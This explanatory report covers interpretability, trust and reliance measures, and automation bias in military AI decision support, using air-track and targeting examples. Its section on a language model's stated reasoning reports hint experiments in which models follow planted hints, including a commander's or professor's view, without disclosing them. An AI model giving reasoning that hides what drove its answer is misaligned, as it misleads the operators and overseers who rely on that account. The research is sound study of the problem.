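# Interpretability and operator reliance on AI decision support in military settings

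## What does AI decision support do for an operator, and what counts as relying on it well?

A military decision-support system is software that offers an identification, a ranking or a recommendation, which an operator may accept or reject. The operator may be an analyst watching drone footage or a commander choosing between courses of action. Armed forces have used such software for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes the older kind as rule-based. A planning tool, for example, computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same input always gives the same output. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large volumes of data, and people often cannot follow the steps from input to output. Engineers call such a model opaque, or a black box, and call a model interpretable if a trained user can follow its steps.

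Opacity matters in this setting because an operator has to decide what to do with the system's output. Operators who cannot see how a system arrived at a recommendation may follow it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Researchers have tried to measure both errors, mostly with civilians and occasionally with soldiers or cadets, but their results are easy to misread if the terms are not clearly defined.

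### From sensor data to a decision

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two examples of AI decision support already in the field. The United States' Maven Smart System combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to help staff identify targets. Ukraine's Delta pools battlefield sensor data, lets users query the data and offers recommendations based on them. Most military systems of this type are still in research and development, according to the paper.

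Nadibaidze and colleagues list designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving a target as stages of targeting, and note that a decision-support system could inform any of them. In a simple case, a camera records a vehicle, software detects it and labels it hostile, an analyst accepts or rejects the label, other staff vet the target, a commander approves a strike and a crew carries it out. The human decision therefore comes between the system's output and the action. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects a target and applies force without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

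However, there is usually more than one human decision. A label that the analyst accepts becomes part of what the commander receives, and the commander may never look at the original image. Several people could then approve a wrong label, although only the first had much chance of catching it. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that the word "support" assumes these systems assist human decision-making, when some uses appear to diminish the human role.

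### Trust, reliance and error

Most researchers borrow their definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 called it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the system's advice. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, but they can observe reliance directly.

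Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two experiments on explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. One team reported that explanations raised trust, which it measured as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Another team measured trust with a survey scale and reported that explanations left it unchanged. The results look contradictory only because the teams used the word "trust" for different things.

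Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. Workload, self-confidence and the risk attached to the task also affect reliance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that taking the advice is the best option available. An operator may also trust a system in general but reject a particular recommendation.

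Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator can do this only if wrong advice differs from right advice in some way they can detect. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the system if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Case-by-case judgement helps only against systematic errors, so anything meant to assist that judgement, including a view of the model's reasoning, must have the same limit.

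Operators can rely on AI decision support too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that deserves to be followed. Automation bias leads to commission errors, where a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts a false "hostile" label. It also leads to omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a launcher that the software did not mark.

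Whenever the system does give advice, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Under-reliance: right advice lost |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: a commission error | Correct rejection |

Kahn and colleagues used this scheme with blunter labels in an aircraft-identification task. They coded following incorrect advice as "automation bias" and rejecting correct advice as "algorithm aversion". But a single mistake does not establish a tendency. A person may keep a wrong answer because they dislike algorithms or because they are confident in the answer, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish the two with their design. The table leaves out omission errors because they arise when there is no advice to follow or reject. The experiment could not capture them either,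 since participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answers.

### Measuring reliance

If an operator's final answer matches the system's, the advice may have persuaded the operator, or the operator may have already agreed with it. To tell these apart, most experimenters ask for an answer, show the advice, then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found this sequence in 20 of them. The participants were also novices in 20 of the 22, so the standard measures were developed almost entirely with people who had no professional stake in the task.

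Two-step experiments ask people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is also a known technique for reducing over-reliance, one of three that *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) mentions from earlier work. An operator whose screen shows the image and the system's label together does not have this protection, so two-step experiments may find lower rates of over-reliance than occur in a working headquarters.

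The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of all final decisions that match the system's output. It includes the cases in which operator and system agreed from the start. The switch rate leaves those out: it is the number of times the operator changes an answer to match the system, divided by the number of initial disagreements. For numerical judgements researchers use weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. An operator who first counts 40 vehicles, receives a count of 60 from the system and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down.)

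None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair that does:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the operator's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the operator switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the operator's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the operator kept the first answer.

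Both measures run from 0 to 1, and an operator with perfect discernment would score 1 on each. They exclude cases where the operator's first answer matched the AI's advice, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the operator relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

That exclusion matters in the aircraft task, where Kahn and colleagues report 1,592 trials for their civilian comparison group and class 45.1% of them as algorithm aversion. The group's 702 members each completed five easier trials, and an algorithm supplied the advice about 45% of the time. That comes to roughly 1,580 trials, so the reported total appears to include all the easier trials with algorithmic advice, not only those in which the advice contradicted the first answer. If so, some of the people the study counts as averse had already answered correctly, received the same answer from the algorithm and had no reason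 to change theirs.

### Sixty disagreements

A hypothetical example shows how the measures differ. Two operators each work with the same system on a task with two possible answers, friendly or hostile. Each operator disagrees with the system in 60 cases. Because there are only two answers, either the system or the operator must be right in each of these cases. For both operators, the system is right in 40 and the operator in 20.

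The first operator switches in 30 of the 40 cases where the advice is right and in 8 of the 20 where it is wrong. The second switches in 20 of the cases where the advice is right and in 18 of those where it is wrong.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, out of 60 disagreements | 38 (63%) | 38 (63%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
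| Correct final answers | 42 | 22 |

The two operators have the same switch rate and the same agreement rate. If each also agreed with the system from the outset in 40 further cases and left those answers alone, both would match it in 78 cases out of 100. But the first operator ends with 42 correct answers in the disputed cases and the second with 22. A switch rate alone cannot show over-reliance, because it includes both good and bad switches.

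Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The first operator passes this test, since always following the system would have given 40 correct answers and always ignoring it would have given 20. The second operator fails, with two more correct answers than working alone would have given but 18 fewer than always following the system.

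The second operator also makes both kinds of mistake often, following wrong advice 18 times and rejecting right advice 20 times. Kahn and colleagues reason that strong automation bias rules out strong algorithm aversion. That is plausible for a general leaning towards or away from machines, but it does not hold for counts of errors, because someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will make many errors of both kinds.

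The rate of commission errors also depends on the denominator. The second operator's 18 commission errors are 30% of all the disagreements and 90% of the disagreements in which the advice was wrong. Published figures vary in the same way. In the aircraft task, the civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of the trials that Kahn and colleagues counted, which included trials with right advice and trials with wrong advice. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the estimate for the same group was 18.2%.

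Good scores on both measures do not guarantee good results with every system. Suppose the first operator moves to a better system, which is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, and keeps the same relative AI reliance and self-reliance. The operator now gets 72 answers right, 60 by following the system and 12 by overruling it, but would have got 80 right by always following it. The operator's judgment, which improved on the mediocre system's results, therefore makes the better system's results worse. These counts also weight every mistake equally, although striking a civilian vehicle is not the same kind of error as missing an opportunity to hit a military one.

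A study by He and colleagues found a pattern close to that of the invented pair. It gave 249 people, recruited online, logic questions with four possible answers and a system that was right on four of every six questions. Participants who underestimated their own scores switched to the system's answer in 50% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged their scores accurately. But the underestimators ended with the correct answer after 65% of disagreements, compared with 53% for the accurate group. The difference was mainly in relative self-reliance, which was 0.67 for the underestimators and 0.41 for the accurate group.

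The researchers sorted people by subtracting their actual score from their estimate, so anyone who happened to do well was more likely to land among the underestimators. This finding therefore does not show that modesty improves judgement. Some of the underestimators then went through a tutorial and a second set of questions, and their results fit this explanation. Their switch rate hardly changed (0.47 before, 0.48 after), but their accuracy after a disagreement fell from 0.68 to 0.44. Each set contained only two pieces of wrong advice, so one lucky or unlucky choice changes a person's self-reliance a lot. The result is still useful for the narrower question of how to measure reliance, because the same people switched about as often but did much worse.

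A reliance score that accounts for whether the advice was correct can still mislead if it combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. When a system is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow it slightly more often will raise the combined score, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

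### When trust and behaviour part

Questionnaires give some information about behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of .425. Their reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

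In other experiments, trust and reliance did not change together. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Schemmer and colleagues found a change in behaviour with no change in trust. They asked 199 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of them saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the system's verdict. Average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. Relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%, but relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance that trust questionnaires alone would have missed.

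The same caution applies to the military comparison. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested scored slightly higher than the civilians on trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but changed their answers after advice less often (in 14% of trials against 23%). This may be partly because the questionnaire asked about AI in general, not the aid they were using. Skill probably matters more, since cadets correctly identified 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds and civilians 52%, so the cadets more often had a right answer to keep.

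## How do interpretable and opaque models differ in what an operator can check?

A decision-support system can give wrong advice because an input is false, as when a database lacks a flight plan that an airline filed, or because the model produces a wrong output from true inputs. An operator can therefore check the inputs, the step from inputs to output, or both. With an interpretable model, the operator can follow that step and see which inputs are worth checking. With an opaque model, the operator cannot, so engineers add post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has produced its output.

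### Models whose steps a person can follow

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a computer checks in order until one applies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida.

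A decision tree also consists of conditions, but each answer determines the next question until the path ends in a prediction. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), early decision-support systems, from the 1970s on, relied heavily on complex trees.

A scoring system gives each fact a whole number of points and adds them up. One of Rudin's examples has five items and converts the total into a risk of arrest within three years of release: 50.0% for a total of 1, and 73.1% for a total of 2. An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input:

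output = constant + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + …

In an additive model, the curve for an aircraft's speed might stay flat up to the speed of an airliner and rise after that. Because the model only adds the curves' values together, an operator can read each curve without knowing the others. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs.

Models of these types can still be unreadable. Rudin notes that older algorithms may use 200 logical conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds the curves and contours of popular additive models so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against their knowledge of the subject. To fix this, he restricts each paired term to a simple bell-shaped surface, and he reports accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six benchmarks.

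Rudin's remedy is to penalise size during training. The algorithm looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of conditions

With λ at 0.01, it keeps an extra condition only if that condition cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

### An air-track score

Suppose an air-defence system scores unidentified aircraft on three facts and raises an alert at 3 points. An airliner's transponder, which identifies the aircraft to radar, has failed, and the pilot has left the usual route to avoid a storm. The airline filed a flight plan, but the system's copy of the flight-plan database is out of date.

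| Item | Points | Airliner with its plan in the database | Same airliner with the plan missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transponder reply | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Off a civil route | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Filed flight plan | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 3 (alert) |

The operator can see that a flight plan on record would have reduced the score to 0, and can call civil air traffic control to find out whether the airline filed one. The operator can also see that the score treats "no plan filed" and "no plan in our copy of the database" the same. Someone who knows the rule can expect this systematic error whenever the database is out of date.

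A controller could also challenge the rule itself, for example by arguing that leaving the route should not count during a storm. The airliner would then score 2 and trigger no alert.

However, the score does not show that the database is stale. A hostile aircraft with no transponder reply and no flight plan, flying off the civil routes, would also score 3 from the same items. The operator knows exactly how the system reached its output and which entry is missing, but has to ask about that entry to find out whether the database is stale.

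### How image classifiers and language models reach an output

A deep neural network that classifies images starts with the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces a number for each possible label, such as "tank" or "lorry", and software rescales these numbers so they add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on labelled images.

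All of this is ordinary arithmetic, and an engineer with access to the network could print every step. But Alarcon and Capiola (2025), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, point out in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* that a person could not take in all that information even if it were available. They call such networks theoretically explainable but not necessarily understandable. An operator has no grounds for disputing one weight among millions in the way they could dispute a point given for leaving a civil route.

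In a large language model, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process produces both the sentence that identifies a vehicle as a launcher and the sentence that gives the reasons for that identification.

Military platforms often combine several types of model. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data-integration platform from the US company Palantir, in which vision models detect and track objects and language models search text for intelligence. Palantir claims that the platform can also notify users automatically based on rules they define. An operator could read the rule behind a notification, such as "a launcher has entered this area", but not follow how the vision model identified the launcher.

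### Attributing an output to its inputs

Suppose a neural network that raises an alert for anything above 0.70 gives the same airliner a score of 0.91. Besides the three yes-or-no inputs, the network has dozens of others that make no difference for this track. (With only those three, anyone could list its eight possible outputs.) From the score alone, the operator cannot tell what to ask air traffic control about.

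A common remedy is Shapley-value attribution, which divides the output among the inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes SHAP, the best-known version, as a post-hoc technique for attributing each feature's contribution to a prediction. The contributions add up to the output:

output = base + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + …

0.91 = 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.16

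The base of 0.20 is the network's average output over a reference set of tracks. The missing transponder reply adds 0.40, the departure from the route adds 0.15, and the missing flight plan adds 0.16.

To find these numbers, the method treats all the inputs as unknown and then reveals them one at a time, recording how far each one moves the average output. The size of each move depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. Suppose the missing flight plan adds 0.05 when it comes first, 0.10 when it comes second and 0.33 when it comes last. Three inputs have six possible orders, and the flight plan takes each position in two of them, so its contribution is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.33 + 0.33) / 6 = 0.16. In general, for n inputs, the contribution of input i is

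φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known.

The 0.16 is an average over the orders in which the facts can be added, so it doesn't show how much the output would change if the entry were corrected. An operator who learns that the airline did file a plan might subtract 0.16 from 0.91, get 0.75 and leave the alert in place. With the other two facts known and the flight plan unknown, the average output is 0.91 − 0.33 = 0.58. If one in five reference tracks lacks a flight plan, 0.58 equals 0.2 × 0.91 plus 0.8 times the output for the same aircraft with a plan. That output must be about 0.50, well below the alert level.

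A more basic limit is that an attribution shows which inputs moved the output, but not whether those inputs were true. A hostile aircraft with the same three recorded facts would get the same output of 0.91 and the same three contributions.

### Other ways to explain an output

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the opaque one around a single case. Software makes many slightly altered copies of the track, runs them through the network and fits a short formula or rule to the results. An operator can use it to check whether the network's output changes sensibly when the inputs change slightly, for instance whether it rises as an aircraft turns towards a warship. However, some of the altered copies may describe aircraft that could not exist, and a different set may produce a different formula. The surrogate may also be wrong about cases that differ a little more from the original.

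Counterfactual explanations give a small change to the input that would reverse the output, such as "with a flight plan on record, there would be no alert". This works well in the case of the stale database, because the operator can look up the flight plan, and anyone with access to the network can confirm the explanation by rerunning the track with that change. But there are usually several such changes. If a transponder reply would also have cancelled the alert, a screen that mentions only the transponder will lead the operator to check the wrong thing. Rudin adds that the smallest change may differ from one person to the next.

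Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most affected the label. An operator can use one to check whether the network responded to a vehicle or to something in the background. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition. She thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

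But a saliency map shows only where the evidence lies. In another of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a single photograph of a dog. A map that highlights a gun turret fits a working tank, a wreck and an inflatable decoy equally well.

A confidence score such as 0.91 is a probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 91% of the tracks that score 0.91 turn out to be hostile. An operator can't check this from a single output, only from records of many past outputs and what each aircraft turned out to be. Even good records apply only to conditions like those in which they were collected.

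Operators can also check the source data, such as the original image, the radar plot, or the time of the last database update. In the airliner case, a line on the screen reading "flight plans last updated 14 hours ago" would be more useful than any explanation of the network's calculations, because it would help the operator judge whether the input is correct. However, source data does not show how the model used the input, and a cropped image may leave out the school bus next to the target. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these displays leads people to better decisions.

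### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An officer who asks why one course of action ranks above another will usually get a fluent explanation. That explanation is useful for checking the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model produced the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what a faithful account of a model's reasoning requires. Each stated step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning must disclose every critical cause. They also look for sound logic, though an account of bad reasoning can be faithful. In one of their examples, researchers examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal features included something like a lookup table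 for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one but omitted the lookup.

Most of the evidence comes from tests with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

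Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test with 12 models whose weights are public. Hints towards wrong answers changed 10,276 responses, and the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that his criterion was broader. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate to 82.6%. These rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general, but in both studies the models did not mention some of the influences on their answers.

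Which text the operator sees also matters. Using a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working text but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the working text, and a keyword count cannot distinguish between the two. Either way, an operator who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

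The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that resembled social pressure. They acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%. If a military prompt included the commander's view of a target and a model behaved the same way, staff could receive an assessment that followed that view but cited only sensor data.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers. They also found that repeated sampling sometimes revealed the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at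 least one of 16 responses mentioned it reached about 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

Their distinction is fair, and it means that a model's written reasoning can still have some value when the model fails a hint test. But the distinction is of little help to an operator, who normally reads one response and cannot check a cause that the response leaves out.

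Looking inside the model has not yet solved the problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but made the error in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

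They then gave another AI system transcripts of many such cases and asked it to predict which edits would matter. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions, though human analysts might do better with them. An operator who suspects that the commander's view influenced an assessment can adapt the researchers' method by deleting that view from the prompt and running the request several more times.

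### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her central argument is that an explanation with perfect fidelity to the original model could replace it, so nobody would need the opaque model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

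Even if an explanation model closely matches the original model's predictions, it may not be faithful, because two models can reach the same predictions from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS did not use it. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

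She also argues that opaque scores are hard to combine with outside knowledge. Suppose an air-defence operator learns that a nearby airport has lost power, which could explain why an aircraft has disappeared from the civil system. With the points score, the operator can see that airport failures are not included and can discount the items they affect. If a network outputs 0.91 instead, the operator does not know whether that number already accounts for the failure, or how far to lower it if it does not.

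Complicated systems are also more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if typists get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

The fidelity argument has limits. An explanation can omit most of a model's arithmetic and still be right about which factors mattered, which is why Barez and colleagues do not require a chain of thought to report every internal computation. An explanation that is right nine times out of ten could also be useful, just as an imperfect decision-support system can be. But the operator doesn't know which explanations are wrong, and must now judge both the system's output and its explanation, either of which may be mistaken. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where an interpretable model of similar accuracy is available.

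### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Alarcon and Capiola report the common view that opaque models are often more accurate than interpretable ones, but add that the trade-off is less straightforward than people once thought. Rudin says it is a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She criticises a chart in a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The chart shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but it has no units on its axes and no data behind it.

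Rudin's evidence that interpretable models can perform as well as black boxes comes mainly from tabular data, where each column has a meaning, such as speed, altitude or number of prior offences. A three-rule list for predicting arrests had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to explain a black box, interpretable models performed just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results improved performance more, because it exposed faults in the data.

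She also offers a theoretical reason. If many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She suspects that such large, varied sets of good models are common but does not prove it.

Later work partly supports her. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small tables, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of additive models that found strong evidence against the trade-off. Its own study covers 216 datasets, but all 16 methods are interpretable, so it cannot show how an opaque model would have performed.

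Opaque models have also improved since 2018. Developers now pretrain large neural networks on artificial tables and apply them to new data without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such network, from the Chinese company Bairong. It ranks 11th of 99 methods on a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, with an Elo rating of 1,676 against 1,000 for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. On the regression tasks of a second benchmark, the methods the paper lists as still ahead of it are also pretrained networks. Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another, not by how much, so a large lead may rest on small differences in error. Even so, Rudin's claim that algorithms differ little on tabular data needs to be retested against these networks.

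Images are a harder case, because a single pixel has no meaning that a short rule could use. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy for images. As an alternative, she proposes a network that compares parts of an image with stored examples. To identify a sparrow, it matches the bird's head and throat to those of known sparrows and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are nearly as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from.

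An operator could check whether a match between two turrets looks reasonable. But the network learns its measure of similarity from data, so the operator can see which parts it matched but not why it scored them as similar. The case for replacing opaque models is therefore considerably stronger for air tracks in a table than for vehicles in drone footage.

### Complexity, commercial secrecy and classification

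Complexity is one cause of opacity, and it remains when a model is published. Anyone can download the 12 models that Young tested, but they are too complex for a person to follow their calculations from prompt to answer.

Commercial secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), two researchers who work for the Dutch armed forces, describe the same problem in defence procurement in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. They write that companies often keep their methods secret for fear of losing a competitive advantage, and suggest contracts that keep a system closed to the market but let government partners audit it. An audit would reveal a hidden scoring rule in full, but a deep network would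 still be about as hard to follow.

Security classification restricts knowledge of a system to people with clearance. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes opaque AI within classified decision-making as one black box inside another, because legislators and courts cannot see the decision and the officials who make it cannot fully understand the AI's advice. Secrecy and opacity can also occur separately. An operator with clearance could read every line of a classified points score, while a neural network described in public journals remains opaque to everyone.

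Armed forces have a reason for secrecy that Rudin's civilian examples lack. Some worry that people will game a published score, but Rudin argues that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so people who raise their credit score should become more creditworthy. This argument does not apply to an enemy, who can lower an aircraft's threat score by filing a false flight plan without making the aircraft less dangerous. The military can classify the scoring rule to keep it from the enemy while still letting the operator read it.

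### New conditions and deceived sensors

Explanations can also become less reliable when conditions differ from those in the training data (data shift). Lindelauf and Meerveld write that explainability in object detection, which militaries use for target recognition, often degrades under data shift. They don't measure the size of the effect, but the air-track example shows how it can happen.

Suppose the network gives a track a 0.91 probability of being hostile, or odds of about 10 to 1, and this is well calibrated in a region where 20% of unidentified tracks are hostile. The system then moves to a busier region where only 2% are hostile, but hostile and civil aircraft each look the same as before. The odds fall by a factor of about 12, so the same track now has about a 45% probability of being hostile. The screen still shows 0.91, and the attribution still adds up correctly from a base of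 0.20.

Rules also become outdated. If a war closes part of the airspace, nearly every airliner will be off its usual route, and the extra point will no longer help distinguish civil aircraft from hostile ones. An operator who can read the score can see this and ignore the item. The network's user would see only that leaving the route had added 0.15.

Deception is harder to catch, because an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model has received false data. For example, a hostile aircraft might transmit a civil transponder code, have a false flight plan on file and leave the route. It would get 0 points for the transponder, 1 for leaving the route and −3 for the flight plan, for a total of −2. The operator could follow every step of this calculation and still misjudge the aircraft. Knowing the rule does at least show the operator that a low score depends largely on what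 the aircraft's own side chose to declare.

With images, whether an operator can detect a deception by checking the original photograph depends on the kind of deception. An inflatable tank may look real to both the network and the operator, and a saliency map will highlight its turret just as it would on a real tank. The photograph does not help, since the decoy is in it. But if an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, the network may report a lorry while the operator sees a tank in the same photograph. The operator can therefore catch the altered image from the photograph, but needs another kind of sensor to detect the decoy, such as a thermal camera that shows no heat from an engine.

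## What did experiments with earlier military automation find about reliance?

Operators may not check a recommendation even when they could compare it with a photograph or another sensor. By the 1990s, as aircraft and military systems acquired more automated aids, psychologists were measuring how often this happens. They set each aid's error rate in advance, so they knew which advice people should have rejected. Most participants were American students, and the tasks imitated flying an airliner or searching terrain for a soldier.

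### Gauges, waypoints and an imperfect monitor

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the right button. Half also had a monitoring aid, which announced these events on screen and told them what to do. Skitka warned this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty directives, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

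The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive for another six. Students using the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. They made commission errors more often, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

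Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a warning about modern cockpit design. The abstract of the 1999 paper also reports that participants without automation outperformed those with it. This is true for the 12 events on which the aid failed, but the NASA figures show that participants with automation did better across all 100 events.

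| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong directive | about 6 (by subtraction) | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

(The NASA report's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but 3.56 out of 6 is 59%.)

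With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. Each failure lost roughly four times as many correct responses as each correct announcement gained. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five. However, people might check a worse aid more carefully, and the calculation counts every event equally, which would be wrong for a weapon system.

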